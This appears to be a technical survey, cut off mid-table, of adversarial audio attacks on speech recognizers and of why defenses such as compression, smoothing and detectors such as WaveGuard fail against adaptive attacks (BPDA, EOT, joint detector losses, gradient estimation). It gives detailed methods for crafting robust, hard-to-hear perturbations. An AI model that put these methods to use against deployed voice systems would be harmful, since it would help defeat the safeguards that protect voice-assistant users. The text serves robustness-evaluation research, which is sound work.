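# Defenses and detectors for audio adversarial examples and how adaptive attacks broke them

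## Speech recognizers, adversarial audio and how both are measured

An audio adversarial example is a recording with a small added signal, called the adversarial perturbation, computed to make a speech system give a wrong output. A listener still hears the original words, perhaps with a faint hiss, but the system transcribes a different sentence or mistakes one speaker for another. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made an open-source recognizer transcribe every recording they tried as whatever sentence they chose. Other researchers were proposing defenses by the end of that year. Many of those defenses stopped existing attacks but failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get past a defense the attacker knows about.

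A targeted attack forces an output the attacker chose, such as a command to a voice assistant. An untargeted attack only has to cause errors, which is much easier. Carlini and Wagner saw little use in untargeted attacks, since making a recognizer write "sentense" for "sentence" gains an attacker nothing. But Olivier and Raj (2022) point out in *There is more than one kind of robustness* that heavy errors can matter, because someone could use them to slip hateful speech past an automatic filter.

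Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box setting, they can see the model's weights and compute gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each input number would change the output. In the black-box setting, they can only send audio and read the output. Some black-box attackers compute the perturbation on a public model and hope that it also works on the hidden one, as in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Even a white-box attacker may run an oblivious attack, which takes no account of the defense in place.

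### From sound wave to text

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at regular intervals. Speech recognizers usually work with 16,000 of these measurements, or samples, per second, each a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. A five-second clip is therefore a list of 80,000 numbers, and an attacker who has the file can slightly change any of them.

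Most recognizers process that list before passing it to a neural network. They cut it into short, overlapping frames and apply a Fourier transform to each (the short-time Fourier transform), which gives the strength of every frequency in that frame. Then they pool the frequencies into mel bands, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly matching the resolution of human hearing, and take logarithms. Some systems apply one more transform to get mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact summary of the spectrum's shape. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) describes a recognizer that starts from 80 log-mel values, computed 100 times a second.

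The network maps these features to probabilities over letters, word pieces or speech sounds, and a decoder searches for the text that best fits those probabilities. Most early attacks targeted three systems. Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech is a recurrent network that outputs probabilities for single letters 50 times a second. Kaldi, a toolkit also used in commercial products, scores phonetic units with a neural network and combines them into words with a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method. Google's Lingvo has an encoder that processes the whole clip and a decoder that produces the transcript piece by piece. Later work mostly attacks wav2vec 2.0, which takes raw audio samples as input, and OpenAI's Whisper, an encoder-decoder model trained on about 680,000 hours of audio.

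Everything before the decoder's search is differentiable, so it is possible to calculate how changing each audio sample would change the output probabilities. Developers use this property to train a network, computing an error and adjusting the weights to reduce it. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) explains that an attacker can use the same procedure but keep the weights fixed and adjust the audio instead.

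Defenses are also tested on tasks other than transcription. In command classification, which is much simpler, the model picks one label from a short list. The usual dataset is Speech Commands, which has 65,000 one-second clips of words such as "yes", "left" and "stop". *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) used it alongside two transcription datasets. A defense that works on command classification may not work on transcription, because forcing a model to output one of ten labels is a different problem from forcing it to output an exact sentence out of an almost unlimited number.

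Speaker verification checks who is talking and ignores the words. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, describe its two stages. A user first enrolls by speaking, and the system stores a model of that voice. Later, the system compares a new recording with the stored model of the person the speaker claims to be, and accepts the speaker if the similarity score exceeds a threshold. An attacker usually tries to raise a stranger's score above that threshold.

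### How loud a perturbation is

Carlini and Wagner measured a perturbation by its relative loudness, the peak level of the perturbation minus the peak level of the recording:

$$\mathrm{dB}(x)=\max_i 20\log_{10}|x_i|,\qquad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)=\mathrm{dB}(\delta)-\mathrm{dB}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the recording and $\delta$ the perturbation. A clip whose largest sample is 12,400 has a level of $20\log_{10}12{,}400\approx 81.9$ dB. That peak is about the average implied by the figures in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019). A perturbation that peaks at 350 has a level of 50.9 dB, so its relative loudness is −31 dB and its peak is 2.8 percent of the recording's. Each further 20 dB reduction divides that fraction by ten. Carlini and Wagner compare −31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise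 of a quiet room.

Other researchers report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares energies over the whole clip:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}$$

SNR has the opposite sign, so a higher value means a quieter perturbation. At 20 dB the recording has 100 times the energy of the perturbation, and at 40 dB it has 10,000 times. There is no fixed conversion between the two measures, because perturbations with the same peak can have very different energies. A single click of height 350 and a steady hiss that repeatedly peaks at 350 both score −31 dB in the example above, although over five seconds the hiss carries more than ten thousand times the energy. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) uses SNR because the ear responds more to energy than to the height of single samples. Neither measure accounts for auditory masking,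 in which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in frequency.

### The CTC loss

To steer a recognizer toward a sentence, an attacker needs a number that measures how far the current output is from it. For DeepSpeech, that number is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which its developers also used to train it. CTC solves the problem of aligning letters with audio frames when the training data give the words of a clip but not when each letter occurs, and there are many more frames than letters.

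The network assigns each frame a probability for every letter, for the space, and for an extra "blank" symbol. Merging repeated neighbors and then deleting the blanks turns any sequence of one symbol per frame into a text. With an underscore for the blank, "aab__b" becomes "abb", because the blanks keep the two b's from merging. The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all frame sequences that reduce to it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum.

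Suppose a clip has two frames and the only symbols are "a" and the blank, written "_". The network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second. Three sequences reduce to the text "a": "aa" (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), "a_" (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3) and "_a" (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). The text "a" therefore has a probability of 0.8 and a loss of about 0.22. The empty text has the remaining 0.2 and a loss of about 1.61. An attacker who wanted an empty transcript would change the audio to lower the loss of the empty text, which would raise the loss of "a".

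Real clips have too many possible texts to check them all. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame and reduces the resulting sequence. Beam search tracks many candidate sequences at once, which takes more computation but usually finds a better text.

CTC is still in use. Kingsbury and colleagues trained their IBM model with it, and in September 2026 that model was the fastest on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognizers. According to *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), the most accurate systems mostly generate text with a transformer or large language model decoder, while CTC systems are faster but somewhat less accurate. An attack on a system with such a decoder replaces the CTC loss with the decoder's ordinary prediction loss and is otherwise the same.

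### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner wrote the attack as an optimization problem. Given a recording $x$ and a target phrase $t$, find the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\text{minimize }\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\cdot\text{CTC-Loss}(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second pulls the transcript toward the target. The constant $c$ sets the trade-off between them, with a larger $c$ making the target transcription more certain but adding more noise. The procedure starts with a high loudness limit $\tau$ and adjusts the audio samples by gradient descent, backpropagating through the network and the MFCC computation, until the recognizer outputs the target. Then it lowers $\tau$ and continues until it can find no quieter solution.

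They took 100 clips from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and tried ten wrong target sentences for each. Every attempt produced an exact match. The perturbations averaged −31 dB relative to the recording, and 95 percent fell between −15 dB, where the noise reaches 18 percent of the recording's peak, and −45 dB, where it reaches about half a percent. Each additional letter in the target made the perturbation roughly 0.1 dB louder. Making the recognizer output nothing was easier than making it output a sentence, while getting it to transcribe classical music as speech was harder and took perturbations of −20 dB on average. Generating one example took about an hour on a single graphics card of the time.

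A refined loss, which stops optimizing letters that already match the target, lowered the attack's mean loudness to −38 dB, but those examples reliably fooled only a greedy decoder. The attack's loudness therefore means little unless the decoder is also reported.

The search shrinks the perturbation until nothing smaller works, so the resulting audio lies just inside the region where the recognizer outputs the target. Adding a little random noise or playing the audio through a loudspeaker was enough to push it out of that region. Many defenses are based on this fragility, but it results from the stopping rule, and an attacker can stop earlier with a louder, more robust perturbation.

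### Other attacks that serve as tests

Researchers who propose a defense usually try it on a handful of published attacks, most of them from 2018 and 2019.

Two of these attacks are designed to make the perturbation hard to hear. Schönherr and colleagues confined it to parts of the spectrum where, according to the hearing model behind MP3 compression, people can hardly hear it. Their attack on Kaldi succeeded in up to 98 percent of cases, and no listener in their study made out the hidden text. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, attacked Lingvo in two stages. They first found a small perturbation that produced the target, then reshaped it to stay below the hearing threshold. All 1,000 of their examples worked. They also asked people recruited online whether clips contained any noise. Listeners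 heard noise in 19 percent of the untouched clips, 23 percent of the new adversarial ones and 66 percent of those made by the Carlini-Wagner method, even though that method's perturbations are as quiet as an empty room.

Room-robust attacks are meant to work even after the audio has passed through a loudspeaker, room echoes and a microphone. Qin and colleagues optimized their examples on the loss averaged over many random simulated rooms. In simulated rooms not used for the optimization, over 60 percent of these examples still produced the exact target transcription, compared with none of the Carlini-Wagner examples. The robust perturbations had to be louder, and every listener heard noise in the clips. Qin and colleagues ran these tests only in simulation. *Imperio* (2019) reports attacks on Kaldi with real loudspeakers, which worked even in rooms whose properties the attackers did not know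 in advance.

A universal perturbation is one fixed signal designed to disrupt the transcription of any speech it is added to, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a new one for each clip. Neekhara and colleagues built an untargeted one, about nine seconds long, for DeepSpeech. They counted a success only when the number of edits needed to turn the original transcript into the new one was more than half the original's length. At about −32 dB, the signal succeeded on 89 percent of unseen clips. The same signal also worked on 42 percent of clips against a recognizer of a different design that wasn't used to build it.

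Genetic attacks don't need gradients from the model. The attacker makes many noisy copies of a clip, keeps those that score best, mixes and mutates them, and repeats. An early version targeted Speech Commands classifiers, and Yang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 84 percent when they ran it. Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues (2018), in *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, extended the method to DeepSpeech and added a final phase that estimates gradients by trial. After 3,000 generations, the transcript exactly matched the random two-word target in 35 percent of cases, even though the attack had access to the network's output scores and not just its text. This attack is much weaker than white-box attacks, so stopping it alone is little evidence that a defense is robust.

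Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for untargeted white-box tests. It repeatedly changes the audio in the direction that raises the loss on the correct transcript, and scales the perturbation back whenever it exceeds a fixed limit.

### Error rates, and how current recognizers fare

The word error rate (WER) is the number of substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate a transcript from a reference text, divided by the number of words in the reference. If the speaker said "turn off the kitchen light" and the recognizer wrote "turn on the kitchen lights now", the two substitutions and one insertion over five reference words give a WER of 60 percent. With enough insertions, the WER can exceed 100 percent. The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way with characters instead of words, but researchers divide by different lengths. Neekhara and colleagues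 divide by the length of the original transcript and report an average CER of 1.11 under attack. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) divide by the length of the longer text, so the rate cannot exceed 1.

The choice of reference matters more, because a successful attack can mean a high WER against what the speaker said or a low WER against the attacker's target. Qin and colleagues' perfect attack has a WER of zero against the target.

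The recognizers of 2018 are obsolete, and their successors make far fewer mistakes on ordinary speech. The IBM model, for example, has a WER of 1.32 percent on LibriSpeech test-clean, a standard set of audiobook recordings. The newer systems that researchers have attacked are still vulnerable. Olivier and Raj found that PGD at an SNR of 40 dB, a very quiet perturbation, raised Whisper's WER from a few percent to between 34 and 96 percent depending on model size, and that a modified Carlini-Wagner attack forced an exact target on 53 to 100 percent of a small test set. Whisper was much more robust to random noise than a comparable model trained on less data, but no more robust to untargeted attack. In 2026 Liao and colleagues raised Whisper-small's WER from 4.75 percent to between 61 and 99.5 percent with the four strongest of five existing attacks. Xie and colleagues raised wav2vec 2.0's WER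 from 2 to 35.6 percent at 20 dB with a perturbation computed from only the first seconds of each utterance. Attacks played through the air are less advanced, and Protopopov (2026) notes in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that people can typically hear them.

### Restoring the output and detecting the attack

A defense can try to recover the correct transcript despite the perturbation, or it can try to detect the adversarial clip and reject it, giving the user a warning instead of a transcript. Yang and colleagues evaluate the first kind of defense with error rates and the second with a detection score.

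Compression can fail to restore the correct transcript and still help detect an attack. Suppose the speaker asks "what time is it", the attacker's perturbation makes the recognizer write "open the front door", and after compression it writes "what dime is at". Half the words are still wrong, so compression has not restored the transcript. But a slight change to the audio changed the text completely, which is a strong sign of tampering. Hussain and colleagues use this sign in their detector, WaveGuard. An attacker facing a restoring defense only needs the final text to be wrong, while one facing a detector must also avoid being flagged. However, an attacker who only wants to stop a voice assistant from working succeeds even when the detector rejects the command.

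Most detectors give each clip a suspicion score and reject those above a threshold. The usual summary of a detector's performance is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial clip scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, it can be high even when every workable threshold produces too many false alarms. If one clip in 10,000 is adversarial and the detector flags 1 percent of the benign ones, there will be about a hundred false alarms for each real attack. The AUC also depends on which adversarial clips are in the test. A detector that perfectly separates oblivious attacks from benign clips may do no better than guessing once the attacker optimizes against its score.

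## What an adaptive attack is and how it defeats a defense

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defender has completely specified the defense. The attacker may use any knowledge of the defense and must respect only the threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. For example, a threat model might say that the attacker wants the model to output an exact target sentence, has the model's weights, and can change each audio sample by up to 100. An attack that changes samples by 1,000 may be informative, but it does not refute a claim of robustness up to 100. If the defender modifies the defense after a test, the attacker may adapt the attack to the new version.

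An attacker who can only send queries can still design an attack around a defense, so an adaptive attack need not be white-box. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested white-box and black-box attackers, each with and without knowledge of the defense. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows how each defense works but has no access to its weights or gradients.

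### Why the attacker gets to know the design

Adaptive attacks assume that the attacker knows which defense is in use, although real attackers often don't. The assumption comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle (1883) requires a system to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) applies the principle to machine learning. It allows the defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and if an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every clip meet both conditions. A fixed random pattern added to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A secret compression setting is not much better, since an attacker can try the common ones.

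Researchers developed the existing attacks against undefended models or earlier defenses, so the attacks may fail on a new defense merely because their settings do not suit it. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack is an extreme case because its perturbations are fragile. Carlini and colleagues therefore regard surviving an oblivious attack as a bare minimum and as weak evidence that a defense will withstand later attacks.

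An evaluation shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computing time either. Athalye and colleagues argue that a model is not more robust just because an adversarial example takes ten seconds to generate instead of one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) applied the same standard to 12 newer defenses for language models and broke most of them with success rates above 90 percent.

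### Obfuscated gradients

A white-box attacker relies on the gradient to know which way to change each sample. Some defenses make the gradient useless, which researchers call gradient masking. When this follows necessarily from the way someone built the defense, Athalye and colleagues speak of obfuscated gradients, and they describe three causes:

- Rounding, compression and other operations without a usable derivative shatter the gradient, leaving it zero, wrong or undefined.
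- Random changes to the input make the gradient itself random, so a direction computed for one draw may not help with the next.
- Long chains of computation, such as repeated passes through a network that cleans the input, make the gradient vanish or explode, because each step multiplies it by another factor.

Suppose a defense tries to erase small perturbations by rounding every audio sample to the nearest multiple of 256 before the recognizer receives it. A sample of 120 becomes 0. If the attacker adds 5, the sample is 125 and still becomes 0, so rounding erases the perturbation. But if the attacker adds 9, the sample is 129, which is closer to 256 than to 0, so it becomes 256. Rounding has turned a change of 9 into a change of 256, more than 28 times as large.

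Rounding can remove a perturbation or magnify it, depending on how close the sample is to a jump, and the attacker can choose which samples to change. If sample values were spread evenly, about 7 percent of them would be within 9 of a jump, which is more than 5,000 samples in a five-second clip.

An ordinary gradient attack finds none of them. The rounded value stays at 0 for inputs between −128 and 128, then jumps to 256, so its graph is a staircase, with a slope of zero on each step and no defined slope at the jumps. The computed gradient is therefore zero at 120, as it is for nearly every other sample, and the attack never changes the audio. A researcher who saw it fail might conclude that the defense works, although adding 9 to the 120 would still change what the recognizer receives.

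Obfuscated gradients make adversarial perturbations harder for an attacker to find but do not remove them. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine image defenses they examined appeared strong because of this effect.

### Backpropagating through the defense

Write the recognizer as $f$ and the defense's change to the audio as $g$, so that the defended system computes $f(g(x))$. An oblivious attacker optimizes against $f$ alone. If $g$ has a usable derivative, an adaptive attacker can include it in the calculation with the chain rule:

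$$\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(g(x)),t\big)=J_g(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_z\,\ell\big(f(z),t\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss for the target text $t$, and $z$ is the audio after the defense has changed it. The factor on the right gives the direction in which the attacker wants to move $z$. The Jacobian matrix $J_g$ describes how much each sample of $z$ depends on each sample of the original audio, so it converts that direction into changes to the original file.

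Suppose $g$ replaces every sample with the average of itself and its two neighbors. Each original sample then contributes one third to each of three smoothed samples, so its gradient is the average of the gradients at those three smoothed samples. To raise one smoothed sample by 9, the attacker can add 9 to all three originals or 27 to the middle one. Standard machine-learning software computes the gradients automatically. Carlini and Wagner already backpropagated through the MFCC computation, and smoothing the audio first adds one more layer to backpropagate through.

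When a defense cleans the input in a long chain of steps, the exact gradient may exist but be useless. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by a tenth, less than 0.003 percent of it remains. Athalye and colleagues suggest searching only among inputs that the cleaning $g$ leaves unchanged. The attacker writes $x=h(z)$, where $h$ is a differentiable function chosen so that $g(h(z))=h(z)$, and optimizes $z$. The gradient then no longer has to pass through the chain.

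### BPDA and the straight-through gradient

For operations such as rounding, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker finds a smooth function $\hat g$ that behaves roughly like $g$. At each step, the attacker runs the real defense forward to see what the recognizer outputs, but uses the derivative of $\hat g$ when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(g(x)),t\big)\approx J_{\hat g}(x)^{\top}\;\nabla_z\,\ell\big(f(z),t\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

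Many defenses change ordinary audio only slightly, so $g(x)\approx x$. The simplest stand-in is then $\hat g(x)=x$, whose Jacobian is the identity matrix and drops out of the formula:

$$\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(g(x)),t\big)\approx \nabla_z\,\ell\big(f(z),t\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

In the straight-through version, the attacker computes the direction in which to change the audio that the defense passes to the recognizer, then changes the original audio in the same direction.

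In the rounding example, the sample of 120 reaches the recognizer as 0. Suppose the gradient there shows that a higher value would bring the transcript closer to the target. The attacker raises the original sample in steps of 3, to 123, then 126, then 129. The recognizer still receives 0 after the first two steps, but it receives 256 after the third. If 256 proves too high, the next gradient points downward, and the attacker lowers the sample again. The attacker has to keep the real rounding in the forward pass, because otherwise the attack would be optimized against a different system from the defended one. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth stand-in for both the forward and backward passes made the attack much weaker or made it fail.

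Carlini and Wagner used straight-through gradients to make their audio adversarial examples survive MP3 compression. A single such gradient is usually somewhat wrong, but they explain that the errors average out over many steps. Surviving compression required perturbations about 15 dB louder, with a peak amplitude more than five times as high.

The method also depends on a reasonable stand-in. When Hussain and colleagues attacked their own detector, WaveGuard, the straight-through version was enough against rounding and filtering. It failed against two operations that rebuild the audio from a compact description of the speech, so they wrote differentiable versions of those operations for the backward pass. Chen and colleagues found that the identity function worked as a stand-in for variable-bit-rate speech compression but not for constant-bit-rate compression, which changed the audio more.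 They concluded that an attacker would need a better approximation, so the failed attack does not show that constant-bit-rate compression is a robust defense.

### EOT

Some defenses change the audio at random, for instance by adding fresh noise to every clip. The attacker cannot predict the next draw but, under Kerckhoffs' principle, knows the distribution it comes from. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) lowers the average loss over that distribution instead of the loss for a single draw. If $r$ stands for the random numbers that the defense uses, the gradient is

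$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[\ell(f(g_r(x+\delta)),t)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\delta\,\ell\big(f(g_{r_i}(x+\delta)),t\big)$$

At every step, the attacker draws $n$ new sets of random numbers, computes a gradient for each and averages the gradients. Suppose the true slope for one audio sample is 1, and gradients from single draws follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 3. A gradient from one draw then has the wrong sign 37 percent of the time, while the average over 30 draws has the wrong sign only about 3 percent of the time. If the random operation also lacks a derivative, the attacker uses BPDA within each draw.

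Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised the method for objects that a camera might photograph from any angle. They 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial pattern, and an image classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Qin and colleagues' room-robust audio attack applies the same idea by averaging the loss over many simulated rooms.

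EOT generally requires a larger perturbation when the random changes vary more. Carlini and Wagner used it to make audio examples that survived random noise at −30 dB, and the perturbations became about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the peak amplitude. A defense may have billions of possible random draws, but Carlini and colleagues note that a perturbation that works on a moderate number of them often works on the rest.

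### One loss for recognizer and detector

An attacker facing a detector has to fool the recognizer and the detector at once. If $s$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\theta$ its threshold, the attacker can put both goals into one loss:

$$\text{minimize }\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),t\big)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;s(x+\delta)-\theta\big)$$

The second term is positive when the detector would flag the clip and zero otherwise. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection.

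Some detectors allow a simpler formulation. WaveGuard transcribes each clip twice, once as received and once after a change $g$, and flags it if the two transcripts differ too much. An attacker can avoid this by making both transcripts equal the target, so Hussain and colleagues minimized

$$c\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c_1\,\ell(x+\delta,t)+c_2\,\ell\big(g(x+\delta),t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty<\varepsilon$$

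where $\ell$ is the CTC loss of the transcript and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any sample. They gave both transcripts the same weight and ran 5,000 steps, using BPDA for the gradient through $g$. Whenever both transcripts matched the target exactly, they lowered the limit by a fifth and continued.

A joint loss can also mislead the attacker. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and one version of the clip has a CTC loss of 0.9 and passes the detector. The recognizer already outputs the target, so the attack has succeeded with a total loss of 0.9. Another version has a CTC loss of 0.1 but exceeds the detector's threshold by 0.5. Its total is 0.6, so minimizing the loss favors this version even though the detector flags it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack,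 and reports that many evaluations used inconsistent losses. In this example, the attacker could raise $\lambda$ or stop lowering the CTC loss once the transcript is right.

Tramèr and colleagues added terms to the loss only when simpler attacks failed. To break an audio detector that checks consistency over time, they included transcripts of shortened clips in the loss. Against several image detectors, they needed no detection term. They picked a normal image from another class and adjusted the adversarial image until the network's internal activations for the two matched, which left the detector little to distinguish them by.

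### Estimating gradients from outputs

An attacker without access to the weights can estimate the gradient by trial. Changing one sample at a time would take 80,000 queries per step for a five-second clip. Natural evolution strategies (NES) instead add random noise to all samples at once and compare the results:

$$\hat\nabla_x L(x)=\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is a random noise signal, $\sigma$ sets its size, and $L$ is the loss computed from the output of the whole system, including the defense. The estimated gradient points toward noise that raises the loss and away from noise that lowers it. Chen and colleagues used 50 noisy copies per step in their main tests.

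This method needs no derivative of the defense. In the rounding example, noise with a standard deviation of 20 pushes the sample of 120 over the jump at 128 in about a third of the copies, so the estimate reflects the effect of crossing it. The method does worse against random defenses, because the attacker cannot tell whether the added noise or the defense's own random draw changed the loss. Chen and colleagues found that randomized transformations held up against black-box attacks but that white-box attackers could get past them with EOT, so resistance to black-box attacks alone is weak evidence that a defense is robust.

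### An attack with no distortion limit must succeed

Before trusting a failed attack, researchers can check whether the attack itself works. The most useful check is to remove the limit on distortion. Let $x$ be the original clip and $x'$ an ordinary recording, of the same length, of someone speaking the target sentence. The attacker may choose

$$\delta=x'-x,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad x+\delta=x'$$

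This "perturbation" replaces the whole recording. Because $x'$ is normal speech, a usable recognizer must transcribe it correctly and a usable detector must let it through. A solution therefore exists whatever the defense, if distortion is unlimited and the clip is long enough to hold the sentence. For a speaker verifier, $x'$ would be a recording of the enrolled person.

If an attack still fails with no limit on distortion, the attack is faulty. It may have a useless gradient, too few steps or a poor loss function. The ordinary gradient attack on the rounding defense would fail this check because its gradient is zero, so it never changes the audio.

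Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the distortion limit and extending the plot until the attack always succeeds. When an attack has no distortion limit, its success rate should always be 100 percent, so they report how much distortion it needed. A defense is broken if an adaptive attack succeeds with about as much distortion as it needs against the undefended model. If the attack still succeeds but needs clearly more distortion or computation, the defense has only made the model harder to attack.

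Other checks compare attacks with each other:

- Allowing more distortion should never lower the success rate.
- White-box attacks should do better than black-box ones, and both should do better than random noise.
- Doubling the number of steps should not help. If it does, the search stopped too early.
- An attack on a randomized defense should succeed when the researcher fixes the random numbers.
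- An attack that takes many small steps should do better than one that takes a single large step.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that the published tests of Sabre, an image defense, failed the last of these checks because a 100-step attack did worse than a single-step one. Single-step attacks are an especially poor test of whether a defense stops targeted attacks on audio. Carlini and Wagner found that single-step attacks could cause transcription errors but could not produce a chosen sentence, because the loss soon stops falling in the direction computed from a single gradient.

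### Why one failed attack does not prove robustness

An attacker needs to find only one perturbation that works, while a defender has to show that none exists. A successful attack puts an upper limit on a model's robustness. If an attacker fools the system at −35 dB, the quietest perturbation that works is at −35 dB or below. A failed attack sets no such limit. It may have failed because no working perturbation exists, or because the attacker used a poor approximation in BPDA, too few samples in EOT or an inconsistent loss.

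Even careful researchers miss attacks on their own defenses. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defenses they studied, even though almost all the developers had run adaptive attacks. Developers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without rethinking it for the new one. The attacks that worked were usually simpler than the ones the developers had tried.

An attack can fail because it is weak, not because the defense is strong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack on a copy of the defense that is as similar as possible but has an adversarial example planted in it. If the attack cannot find the planted example, its failure against the original is little evidence that the defense works. Even if it does, a different attack might still succeed against the original. Only a mathematical proof can rule out every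 adversarial perturbation, and existing proofs cover only perturbations of limited size on particular inputs.

The best available evidence for most defenses is therefore that several people have tried hard to break them and failed. Such attempts are rare. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Each defense needs its own analysis, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do the work. In March 2025, the highest success rate by any agent was 75 percent on simplified teaching versions of image defenses, but only 21 percent on researchers' original code.

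## Compression, resampling, smoothing and filtering of the input

An input transformation is a fixed operation, such as compression or smoothing, that alters every recording before the recognizer receives it. Developers like these operations because they are fast and need no retraining. Researchers borrowed many of them from image recognition, where similar operations had seemed to work. The argument for them has three premises:

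- Perturbations are small and fragile, so a slight change to the audio stops them from working.
- Speech is redundant, so a recognizer can still transcribe a recording that has lost some detail.
- An attacker who knows the operation cannot make a perturbation survive it without making it much louder.

Discarding detail from the audio stops existing attacks with little effect on ordinary users if the perturbations are easily destroyed and speech can still be recognized without that detail. It stops an adaptive attacker only if perturbations designed to survive the processing are also easily destroyed, and many published evaluations did not include such perturbations.

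### How the operations work

Quantization rounds every sample to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, as in the earlier example with a step of 256. A larger step erases larger perturbations but also removes more of the speech.

Smoothing replaces each sample with a typical value from its neighborhood. Yang and colleagues used either the average or the median of a seven-sample window centered on each sample, which spans less than half a millisecond. Suppose the values are 100, 104, 103, 160, 106, 108 and 107, and a perturbation caused the 160. Replacing it with the average, about 113, leaves part of the spike, while replacing it with the median, 106, removes it.

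Downsampling keeps fewer samples per second. A recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so converting it from 16,000 to 8,000 samples per second and back removes everything above 4,000 Hz. Traditional telephone calls carry an even narrower range of frequencies, and people still understand them.

A low-pass filter also removes high frequencies, but gradually. The Butterworth filter, a common design, multiplies the amplitude of each frequency $f$ by

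$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(f/f_c)^{2n}}}$$

where $f_c$ is the cutoff frequency and $n$ sets the steepness. With a cutoff of 4,000 Hz and $n=5$, a tone at 2,000 Hz passes almost unchanged, one at 4,000 Hz keeps 71 percent of its amplitude, and one at 8,000 Hz keeps 3 percent. A band-pass filter removes very low frequencies as well.

Lossy codecs shrink audio files by discarding detail. MP3 uses a model of human hearing to find sounds people cannot hear, and stores them coarsely or not at all. AMR is designed for speech, and many internet calls use Opus. The bitrate determines how much detail survives. A 16-bit recording with 16,000 samples per second takes 256 kilobits per second (kbps), so an MP3 file at 24 kbps has less than a tenth as much data.

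### Attacks that ignore the transformation

Simple transformations stop most attacks that don't account for them. Yang and colleagues tested rounding samples to multiples of 256 against the genetic attack on spoken commands, which could change each sample by at most 5. Rounding cut the attack's success rate from 84 to 2.1 percent and restored the correct label to 63.8 percent of the adversarial clips. It lowered accuracy on ordinary clips only from 89.2 to 89.0 percent. But the test favored the defense, because a change of at most 5 can alter the rounded value only if the sample is already within 5 of a point where rounding switches to the next multiple. If sample values were spread evenly, about 4 percent would be that close.

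Transcripts were harder to restore. Yang and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack to make DeepSpeech write "this is an adversarial example" for 50 clips from each of two datasets. They then transformed the clips and measured the WER against what the speaker had said:

| Transformation | LibriSpeech, clean | LibriSpeech, attacked | Common Voice, clean | Common Voice, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
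| None | 3.1% | 102.8% | 27.5% | 95.9% |
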